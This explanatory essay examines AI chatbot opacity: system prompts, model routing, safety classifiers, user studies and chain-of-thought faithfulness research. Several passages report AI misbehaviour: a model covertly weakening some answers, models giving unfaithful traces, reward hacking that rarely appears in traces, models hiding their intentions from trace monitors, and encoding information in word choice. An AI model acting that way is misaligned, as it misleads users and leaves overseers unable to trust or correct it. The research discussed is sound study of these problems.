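# What users mean when they call an AI model opaque, and what would address it

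## What can be hidden, and from whom

An AI model is opaque to someone who cannot find out what they want to know about it. Users of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use the word for at least five complaints: that the company hides the model's reasoning, that the model follows instructions they cannot see, that it changed without notice, that it refused a request without giving a reason, or that its maker will not say how it trained the model. Companies have responded with several kinds of disclosure, but a disclosure that resolves one complaint can leave the others unresolved. For example, a full account of the training data would not tell a user why the model refused a particular request.

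### One request, from training to answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Much of what shapes the answer dates from months earlier, when the company trained a neural network on a very large body of text. Training adjusted billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until the network predicted text well. Further training on sample answers, and on people's preferences between answers, shaped its tone and how readily it refuses requests. Engineers chose the network's design, the learning procedure and the data, but they did not choose the weights. The philosopher Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes from this that developers do not wholly determine how the finished system solves its problem.

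The complaint about training secrecy belongs to this stage. OpenAI says in the preview system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) that its training data came from the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers. A novelist cannot tell from that whether the data included her book.

When the woman presses send, the company's software adds other text to her question. This software, with its default settings, filters and interface, is the product layer. The most important addition is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user writes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an empirical study of system prompts, reports that they set the assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behaviour, along with safety and legal norms. The software may also add notes from earlier chats, saved preferences, uploaded files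 and search results. People who complain that a chatbot obeys invisible instructions usually mean the system prompt, though any of this added text can affect an answer.

The software also selects which model receives the request, a step called routing. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI described a router that it trained partly on signals such as users switching models, with smaller versions taking over once a user reached a usage limit. The next month, the company was testing a router that moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) lists what else can vary behind one unchanged model name: the exact version, the amount of computation, the service tier, the use of web search, the processing region,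 and the fallback when the first route fails. Some names simply point to the newest release. So a user who says that the model changed may have encountered new weights under an old name, an edited system prompt, or a different route, and she can't easily tell which.

Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, can interrupt a request before the user gets the model's full answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that classifiers run on every request and review everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes systems that stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it, and others that look for patterns across conversations. Complaints about unexplained refusals are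 therefore hard to trace to one part of the system. The model may have learned in training to decline, the system prompt may forbid the topic, or a classifier may have been triggered.

If nothing stops the request, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that the weights produce from all the text so far. Many models first write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem. The company can show this trace, summarise it or withhold it, and users who complain about hidden reasoning are complaining about that choice. Some of them also want to know what actually led to the answer. A trace may report this well or badly, and how well it does so is called its faithfulness.

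The woman sees a paragraph about ibuprofen and perhaps the name of a model.

### Opaque to whom, about what

In everyday talk, people treat opacity as a property of the machine, like its size. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that participants in the debate waver between this usage and one in which opacity describes the situation of the people trying to understand. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Paul Humphreys brought epistemic opacity into philosophy in his work on computer simulations. His 2009 definition makes opacity depend on what someone knows. A process is opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of it.

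On Zednik's reading, an element of a system is relevant to a person if that person can cite it to explain what the system did, so different people need to know about different elements. His example is a bank's system for scoring loan applicants. The teller needs to know what the input fields and the risk score mean. The engineer needs to know which internal variables she might adjust, and the regulator needs to know whether the system complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law.

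Taken literally, Humphreys' definition is too strict for chatbots. Nobody knows every relevant element of one, so every chatbot is always opaque to everybody, and the word no longer distinguishes users with a grievance from users without one. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes Durán and Formanek's 2018 revision, which replaces the elements with the steps of a justification but still requires that a person be able to survey all of them. A narrower definition works better. A system is opaque to a person about a question when that person cannot get a usable answer to it. Under this definition, "ChatGPT is opaque" is incomplete until it names a person and a question, as in "ChatGPT is opaque to its users about which model wrote this reply." Someone can test that claim, and it may be true one year and false the next.

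Whether a system is opaque depends as much on what is being asked as on who is asking. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* separates knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowledge of how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on its actual hardware and data (run transparency). Having one of these does not guarantee having another. Creel wrote about scientific computing, but run transparency fits chatbot users well because several of their complaints are about particular runs. They want to know which system answered on Tuesday, what instructions it had, and whether it was the same system as on Monday. A perfect understanding of the network's architecture would not answer these questions, but a log entry might.

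### Why the answer is missing

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The simplest is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A system prompt is a clear example, because it is written in ordinary language and most users could read it if the company published it. Another form is the reader's lack of expertise, which Burrell calls technical illiteracy. The information may be open, but the reader cannot use it, just as most people could do nothing with a file of weights.

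The remaining form of opacity comes from machine learning itself and its scale. The system optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, and the result does not break down into steps of the size and kind that people use to reason, so the maker can't follow it any better than the user can. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity "in practice", which comes from technical illiteracy, from this form, which is opacity "in principle". Training or a clearer document can help a reader who lacks skills, but neither helps where no human is in a position to understand. The border between the two can move. Humphreys used "impossible to know" to mean impossible within practical limits of time, money and computing power, and Zednik infers that better analytic tools reduce what is impossible to know.

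For chatbots, Burrell's list should have a fourth entry, for information that the company has published and an ordinary reader could follow, but that never reaches the person with the question. For example, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page system card that the model, released in June 2026, would covertly weaken some of its answers.

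*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) describes a category close to this cause, "accidental" opacity, which includes poor interfaces, inadequate documentation and institutional secrecy, but not the opacity intrinsic to complex models. The category is too broad for sorting remedies, because a company can end secrecy by publishing information, but publishing more does little for a reader who never found what was already available.

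A single complaint can also have several causes. If a company released its entire training set, that would end the secrecy and let the novelist search for her book, but nobody could work out from it why the model answered the ibuprofen question as it did.

### Two test cases

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is still opaque to everybody, including its maker, when the question is why it gave a particular answer. Creel notes that an observer with a neural network's input and weights could in principle trace every artificial neuron's response and predict the output, and still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Zednik adds that developers usually have the parameter values already and are often the first to call for further explanation.

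A model is in some respects far less opaque to someone who runs it on her own machine, because she writes the system prompt and knows that the weights have not changed since yesterday. A person who uses the same weights through another company's chatbot has neither advantage. Whoever runs the servers can see the configuration and the logs, but the customer sees only the reply. Neither can tell from the weights which books were in the training data.

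The other case is a model with complete documentation that nobody reads. Suppose the company has published its system prompt, its rules for refusals and a dated record of every change, but a user whose request has just failed knows about none of it. One could argue that the system is not opaque to her, because she could find the answer with a search and hasn't bothered to. This is partly right, since people do sometimes choose not to look inside a system. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites work by Meskhidze (2023) that treats black-boxing as a deliberate method of ignoring details that do not matter for a purpose. A user who ignores a clear notice under the failed request is doing something similar, and the system is not opaque to her.

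If "cannot" has the practical sense that Humphreys gave it, which includes limits of time and effort, then a user who would have to suspect that a document exists, find it, and pick out one paragraph from 319 pages cannot get the answer. The system is opaque to her but transparent to the researcher who read the document on the day of release. The definition leaves where to draw the line between these two users to judgement, but a definition that considered only whether the document exists would not distinguish between them.

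### The remedies and how to judge them

A visible reasoning trace lets the user read some or all of the text the model wrote before answering. A published system prompt shows the company's standing instructions. A changelog is a dated public list of changes, such as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A pinned version lets a customer keep using one fixed release for a stated time.

A behaviour specification sets out how a company wants its models to behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the spec covers the model and not the whole product, and that the models in use do not yet fully match it. A model card accompanies a release and covers intended uses, test results and limits; a system card is a longer version centred on safety. Transparency indices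 score companies on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), for example, includes an item on whether end users can see the intermediate tokens, roughly the reasoning trace.

Four questions apply to each of these: whether the information is public, whether it reaches users when they need it, whether they can understand it, and whether anyone can check it. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) set out a similar list for research data, which it said should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. It also held that publishing more data would not be enough. The first two questions split "accessible" in two, which makes sense for chatbots because a document can be online and still not reach the user who needs it.

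Published information about a model is often incomplete. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines what companies disclose after release, including whether a changelog covers the chatbot or only the API (the interface programmers use to access the model), and whether the company says which API version runs in the chatbot. A thorough changelog for programmers may contain nothing about the product that most people use.

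Turley said in a 2025 statement that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which helps users who already suspect that the model has been switched. When a classifier moves a request to another model, Anthropic puts a notice in the conversation and labels the reply with the model that wrote it, which also informs users who didn't suspect a switch.

Making information understandable takes work beyond disclosing it. The Royal Society judged that making data usable for non-specialists takes far more effort than sharing it with fellow specialists. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

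Checking is the hardest of the four, and part of the difficulty can be proved. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) considers a company that steers a model while it runs, without changing its weights. Let P(w) be the probability that the model gives to the next token w. The company multiplies each P(w) by exp(λ·s(w)), where the score s favours some tokens over others and λ is the strength of the steering, then rescales the results to sum to one. Let Q be any other distribution that uses only tokens the model could already produce. If the company sets s(w) = (1/λ)·log(Q(w)/P(w)), the steered distribution is exactly Q. A different model whose weights yield Q without steering would give identical outputs, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone which of the two systems is running.

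Outsiders can still catch a chatbot breaking its published rules, because the violations show in its outputs, and Camargo allows that timing measurements or access to the token probabilities may reveal steering. But outsiders cannot use the replies alone to trace a bias to the weights, the system prompt or some other part, or to confirm a company's account of where it came from. Both require internal records. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" for each answer, listing the version, the tools, any fallback and any safety intervention. He surveyed the documentation for eight platforms and serving systems as of April 29, 2026, and found parts of such a record but no complete one that users could take with them. Even with a complete receipt, users would have to trust the company until someone outside it could verify the record.

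## What studies of users find

People who complain about chatbots on Reddit rarely say that a model is hard to explain. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted 32,302 reports of problems with seven chatbots and filed only 1.23% of them, about 400, under explainability. In surveys, however, large majorities say they want more transparency about AI. The two results measure different things, and neither directly shows how many users have any of the five complaints.

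### What people complain about unprompted

Li and colleagues searched 51 Reddit forums for mentions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Seven of the forums were devoted to particular chatbots, 24 to AI more broadly, and 20 to general subjects such as films and news. The search covered the period from ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 to June 1, 2025. They used a script to collect the top-ranking posts and their comments, then removed duplicates, posts that named none of the chatbots, and comments of ten words or fewer. This left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

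OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini did the coding. For each problem, it recorded the chatbot, a short description of the risk, a supporting quotation, and one of seven categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions, and two of the researchers named the groups. The team checked the coding by labelling 200 random entries by hand, and the model assigned the same category to 87% of them. That agreement is respectable overall, but at a rate of 1.23%, a sample of 200 would contain only two or three explainability reports, too few to show how reliably the model identifies them. Oddly, one of the paper's coding examples lists a user's comment about ChatGPT's flattering estimate of their IQ under explainability.

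The 1.23% also doesn't cover accountability and transparency, which the framework treats as a separate category. That category accounted for 16.35% of the reports, second only to validity and reliability, which covers wrong or inconsistent answers and accounted for 58.39%. The 1.23% alone understates users' concern about opacity, but the 16.35% overstates it because it includes complaints about unclear prices, billing, deceptive marketing, and a Gemini user's annoyance at having to open the app through the Play Store.

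Some complaints about opacity were probably coded under other categories. One user compared an update to watching a friend being slowly lobotomised, and this was coded under safety, as emotional overreliance. A comment that a model was censored was also coded under safety. If a company quietly changes a model and its answers get worse, users often can't see the cause, so they will probably report bad answers, which count as a reliability problem.

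Li and colleagues also found users who preferred not to know. One pictured ChatGPT as a shapeless, spider-like intelligence and did not want to learn its true form. Another guessed that the average user wants summaries rather than the whole reasoning. The researchers interpret such comments as people choosing to give up explanation for simplicity or to keep a creative partner mysterious. But they quote only a few comments and do not count them, and the second user was speculating about other people, so it is unclear how common the preference is.

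Reddit users differ from chatbot users in general, and top-ranking posts are not typical even of Reddit. The paper acknowledges that older adults and people who do not speak English are probably underrepresented.

### What particular groups ask for

People make more specific requests when they have a particular task in mind. Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, held one-hour online focus groups in December 2024 with 27 people who work with existing research data: doctoral students, academics, data-service staff, and analysts in local government and charities. The participants imagined using a language model to find datasets on fuel poverty. They wanted to know the model's version number, its release dates, and who was responsible for developing and overseeing it, partly so they could report their searches to other researchers. One of their most common requests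 was a direct link to each dataset and its documentation, to show that the model had not invented it. They also wanted an indication of the model's confidence.

They asked for a record that someone else could check. This bears most directly on the complaint about unannounced changes, because a researcher who cannot name the version she used cannot tell a colleague how to repeat the search. However, no specialised tool of this kind existed at the time, so the participants were describing what they expected to want. People may also want less explanation of tools they already know. Nearly all the participants used Google to look for data, and Halstead and colleagues remark that they promoted it freely although it has biases like the ones they feared in language models.

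Young people discussing mental health wanted to see more of a chatbot's reasoning. Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, ran online workshops with 32 young people on Mia, a chatbot first built for professionals in Australian youth services. Participants liked that Mia explained how it had interpreted their words and linked each step of its reasoning, from first inferences to recommendations, to published research. They wanted to judge its conclusions for themselves, and to know who would see their data and how long the service would keep it. The workshops did not test whether Mia's account of its reasoning was faithful, so participants may have valued an explanation that only looked informative.

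Some of them thought a chatbot could disclose too much. Even an accurate prediction that someone's mental health was likely to get worse might make them lose hope or stop using the service. The prevailing view was still that withholding such information by design was disempowering and unethical. Most participants also preferred short answers by default, with more detail on request. This preference is weaker than the Reddit user's wish not to know, because a company could satisfy it without keeping anything secret.

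The people who build these systems disagree about whom transparency is for. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built tools in which several language models pass work to one another. One participant thought it was too early to design transparency for ordinary users and would start with developers, who need to see the inner workings to find bugs. Another mainly wanted users to know what a tool could not do. A third would give developers the details and users a summary. Others, thinking of auditors, wanted to be able to trace how an answer was produced. A complete log of messages between models may therefore give developers what they need without helping a user who asks about ibuprofen.

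The interviewers asked directly about transparency in only one question, but the participants kept raising it when discussing their motives, their daily work and the limits of their tools. So people can be very interested in transparency without being prompted, at least if they have to repair the system when it fails. Even in this group, one participant said that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them." Another described the catch-22 in the paper's title. Organisations need transparency before they can trust a system in the long run, but at first they mostly want proof that it works.

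### Tests of interfaces built to be transparent

Asking people what they want does not show whether it would help them. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) tested a chatbot that recommends laptops. A separate program with fixed rules ranks the laptops, and the language model only writes the accompanying text, so the chatbot can show the actual numbers behind a ranking. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a chart of how well each laptop matches the request, with a written summary. Another click opens a table of the penalties the program gave each laptop.

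Seven people in the UK thought aloud while they completed three searches. The researchers identified seven usability problems and rated each from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical). The ranking explanation was the only problem rated 3, and it troubled four of the seven participants. Several people had trouble with the penalties. One said a higher number suggested the opposite of what it meant. Another could not see what a price penalty of 34% referred to, and was also confused when a laptop lost points for its storage, which they had never mentioned. Three participants opened the comparison window when they meant to open the explanation.

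Seven people are enough to expose problems in a design but not to estimate how common those problems are, and one author did all the coding and rating. The participants were also fairly happy; two praised the ranking, and six said they would use or try such an adviser. Still, the result is useful because the explanation was accurate by construction, but that did not make it understandable, and some people had difficulty finding it.

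In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 US adults to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot built on a small open-weight Llama model. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a diagram of the chatbot's personality, as predicted from activity inside the network. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

To make the predictions, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. They averaged the model's internal activity (its activations) under each instruction and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a vector b for the trait. If a is the activation at the last token of a user's system prompt, the trait's score is a·b/‖b‖, which measures how far a extends in the direction of b. They rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits. In tests on prompts written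 to express each trait at five levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

The participants seemed to need help predicting their chatbot's traits. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, for example overestimating its honesty and underestimating its flattery. Those who saw the diagram rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they wrote about as many versions of their prompts as those who didn't see it (1.64 on average, against 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

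The evidence that the diagram increased trust is weak, although Karny and colleagues report a significant effect. After the chat, the group that saw the diagram rated its trust higher, at 5.60 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). But this was the only one of ten comparisons of questionnaire answers to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the same group had given slightly higher ratings before it saw the diagram. The change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The safer conclusion is that people liked the diagram but did nothing differently because of it. The task was easy and the chat lasted only ten minutes, so a harder task or longer use might produce a different result. If the diagram did raise trust, that would not clearly be a benefit, since users would be trusting the chatbot more without predicting its behaviour any better.

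### Why surveys find so much demand

In national polls, large majorities of US adults support transparency about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, while 12% thought they were. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on the 1,690 respondents to its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), reports that 89% of US adults would require AI companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems.

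Neither question is about the experience of using a chatbot. Someone who tells Quinnipiac that businesses should be more open may be thinking of an employer that screens job applications with AI. Publishing safety tests would not tell a user why a request failed. Agreeing is also easy, because neither question mentions anything people would have to give up or read in return.

The kinds of transparency people say they want depend heavily on how the question is asked. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people in several countries between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency from 1 to 5, and all 13 scored highly, with group averages between 3.97 and 4.75. The researchers then described a low-stakes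 use of a chatbot and asked respondents to pick the three features they would find most useful. The most popular by a wide margin were plain-language explanations (74%), sources (64%) and confidence indicators (48%). Only 20% chose information about training data, and 17% chose the system prompt.

Only the ordinary users saw a scenario about health. In it, 9% chose the system prompt and 44% chose a statement of what the system should not be used for, up from 12% in the low-stakes case. Most people apparently think many disclosures matter but would give up most of them for sources and a clear explanation. A forced choice has its own bias, since a feature that everyone ranked fourth would score zero, but it is probably a better guide than the ratings to what people would use during a task.

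The low rate of unprompted complaints does not prove indifference either. Only 29% of the ordinary users had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of the builders. For model cards, the figures were 32% and 76%. When Smith and colleagues asked the 400 respondents whether their own AI tool offered information about its training data, 112 could not say. People are unlikely to complain on Reddit about a missing document they have never heard of, but they may well say it is important once a survey describes it.

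The builders were also more likely to say that current practices met their needs very well (53%, compared with 28% of ordinary users). This may be partly because they know where to look. Privacy information was available according to 80% of builders but 66% of ordinary users, although companies mostly publish it in policies and settings that anyone can open.

Many people want an explanation only when the stakes are high or something has gone wrong, as the builder in Naik and colleagues' study suggested. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a survey about system prompts, 67.9% of participants definitely wanted some transparency, 21.1% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Surveys include people whose chatbot is working well, whereas forum posts come mostly from people with a problem to report. Those posts will tend to describe the failure and may not mention the missing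 information that would have explained it.

### No ranking of the five complaints

None of these studies ranks the five complaints. The nearest substitutes are the detailed labels in Li and colleagues' Reddit data and the choices Smith and colleagues' respondents made in the low-stakes scenario. The table matches each complaint with the closest label and survey option.

| Complaint | Closest labels on Reddit (share of all reports) | Closest survey option (share picking it in their top three) |
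|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Opaque reasoning, unclear reasoning, lack of reasoning transparency (0.45% together) | Plain-language explanation (74%) |
| Unseen instructions | Obscured prompt and output processing (0.10%) | System prompts (17%) |
| Unannounced changes | Opaque model versioning (0.54%) | None |
| Unexplained refusals | Opaque content moderation (0.42%) | None |
| Training secrecy | Opaque training data and processes (0.20%) | Training data (20%) |

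The Reddit labels in the table add up to 1.7% of all reports. Three vaguer labels might also belong: lack of data source transparency (0.66%), unclear instruction processing (0.49%) and operational opacity (1.17%). Including them would raise the total to about 4% and could change the order. For example, if "lack of data source transparency" refers to training data, training secrecy moves from fourth place to first. These small differences mean little, because the coding model misplaced about one entry in eight even among the seven broad categories.

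The survey column has different weaknesses. It doesn't cover silent changes or refusals, and the plain-language explanation that 74% chose is not a reasoning trace. Those respondents may have wanted a sentence or two on why the answer was right, which a company could provide without showing the trace.

The ranking of the complaints would probably also depend on the user's task. The researchers in Halstead and colleagues' study needed a version number. Participants in the mental-health workshops wanted the evidence behind a recommendation, and Poulsen and colleagues' account of those workshops does not mention version numbers. A useful ranking would therefore require asking the same people about all five complaints and recording what they were trying to do.

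## Hidden reasoning and visible traces

Publishing the full reasoning trace would satisfy users who object that a company withholds it or shows only a summary. It would not help users who want to know about computation the model never put into words. Readers can easily mistake a written trace for a record of that computation.

### How a model comes to write a trace

Each token that a reasoning model writes in its trace becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, compares the trace to a scratch pad. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back through the whole network and can affect the next step.

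Developers teach models to use the scratch pad by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. If the score depends only on the final answer, training rewards a trace for helping the model reach a high-scoring answer, whether or not the trace accurately describes how the model reached it.

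OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem. In the guide's sample response, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens but sees only 162, because the other 1,024 are reasoning.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude, gives a short example of what even a good trace leaves out. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, Claude names Euclid's algorithm and lists the divisions, starting with 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. A reader can check every line, but the text doesn't record why the model chose this method or how it arrived at 147. The network did that work as arithmetic on long lists of numbers before the tokens appeared. Every language model works this way, so some of the computation stays unwritten however much text a company releases.

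### What companies show, and their reasons

Of the four companies compared here, only DeepSeek gives customers the trace itself. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides, Google's guide to thinking in the Gemini API, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

| Company | What programmers get by default | What they can switch on | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The answer and a count of reasoning tokens | A summary | Withheld |
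| Anthropic (recent models) | The answer and an empty thinking block | A summary | Withheld |
| Google | The answer | A summary | Withheld |
| DeepSeek | The answer and the trace | Nothing further | Shown |

OpenAI's guide describes GPT-5.5, but documentation from Vercel, a company that resells access to models, shows how to request the same kind of summary from GPT-6 Astra. These rules are for developers building on the models. Someone using another company's app sees a summary only if the app's developer has turned summaries on and chosen to display them.

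Anthropic shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. On the newest models, even the summary is off by default. The response still includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue where it stopped. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to read the reasoning and finding 600 characters of this encrypted material but no readable text. According to an engineer who posts as bcherny, Anthropic also hid the thinking in the tool's interface because most people don't look at it, and this change caused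 confusion in one outside analysis.

Asking the model directly may not work either. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and it has a refusal category for such requests, "reasoning_extraction".

The companies' main reasons for withholding traces are competition and safety. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for misbehaviour. It also did not want users to see what it called an unaligned chain of thought. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the statement in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted competitive advantage as stopping rivals from training their own models on OpenAI's reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision. Anthropic says only that summaries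 prevent misuse. It leaves summaries out by default so that the answer starts to appear sooner.

Developers have reason to worry about copying, because a smaller model can be trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and a trace gives it far more to learn from than an answer does. Kahn reports that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling leading models, including their reasoning steps. DeepSeek doesn't explain in its guide why it shows the trace. Hiding the trace would protect little for models whose weights it has released, such as R1, because anyone can run these models and read their traces.

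Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept the copying argument and add that a trace may contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. They also give some support to OpenAI's argument about monitoring, warning that if developers penalise a model for what it writes in the trace, it may learn to hide its intentions and keep the bad behaviour. A company whose customers read every raw trace would be under pressure to make the traces polite and on-message. It could still let selected outsiders read them, as Davies and Bearman recommend. In a pilot assessment, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read raw traces that were hidden from customers, under agreed terms.

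Summaries of the reasoning add another difficulty, because the customer can't check them against the full trace, which she receives only in encrypted form. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning and are written by a different model from the one the customer chose. Even an accurate summary may not show what led to the answer, because the trace itself may not.

### Whether a trace explains the answer

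Many researchers treat written reasoning traces, known in research as chain-of-thought, as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers published an experiment that tests this assumption. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes its design and main results. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and added hints that pointed to an answer. The six kinds of hint included flattery of the user's opinion (sycophancy), visual patterns, metadata, and information that would be unethical to use.

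The logic is simple. Suppose a model answers B to a plain question and C when the same question comes with a hint that favours C. The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably changed the answer. If the trace is faithful, it should mention the hint. The researchers set aside the cases in which the hint made no difference and calculated

faithfulness = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the trace mentioned it) ÷ (all cases where the hint changed the answer).

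When a hint changed the model's answer, the full reasoning trace revealed this in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful traces were also longer than the faithful ones, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness.

A variant of the experiment looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a shortcut. Reinforcement learning made models rely on the hints more, but the hints appeared in their reasoning traces in under 2% of cases. This result matters more than the 25% figure because it suggests that training can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut that rarely appears in its trace.

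*Reasoning for No Reason*, a report in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the hint experiment's prompts were simpler than many real tasks. A model given the answer could repeat it without needing the trace. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that on harder problems a trace can still contain enough for developers to monitor a model, even if it leaves out some influences. METR suggests treating the trace as a tool for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. If a model has to write down a plan to carry it out, someone monitoring the trace can catch the plan. This is a good defence of monitoring, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why she got a particular answer to a short question, a situation much closer to the hint experiment.

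Newer models acknowledge hints more often on average, but they differ widely. Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, asking each question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this share better than its size did. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which matter most in ordinary conversation, 53.9% of the time. Only appeals to consistency had a lower rate, at 35.5%.

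Using a keyword search, Young also found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. If the difference is real, withholding traces often deprives users of information that is missing from the answer, even though traces are imperfect explanations.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Young found in related work that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Deciding whether a trace "acknowledged" a hint is partly a judgement about wording. For example, a trace might mention that the user prefers C and then argue for C on other grounds.

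The kind of hint can matter as much as the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2%. A single faithfulness score for a model hides differences of this size.

It isn't clear whether further training will make reasoning traces more faithful. In the original experiment, rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness a little and then stopped helping. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later result in which similar training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. It also cites evidence that some models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning, and that corrupting a late step in the trace may not change the answer.

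Davies and Bearman describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer it has already reached, a problem hint tests are suited to detecting. It may need to write the tokens in order to compute, although the words don't describe the computation. Researchers look for this by altering the trace and checking whether performance drops. Or the model may encode information in its choice of words, where an ordinary reader can't see it, and researchers look for this by paraphrasing the trace. Outsiders depend mostly on company reports for the leading closed models, and none of the three largest US developers publishes results for all three kinds of test. Anthropic continues to report some unfaithful thinking in its system cards, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios.

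### Recurrent depth and Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. That week the technology publication The Information reported that the company had built the model with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation between written tokens. OpenAI disputes the report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), and Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the design.

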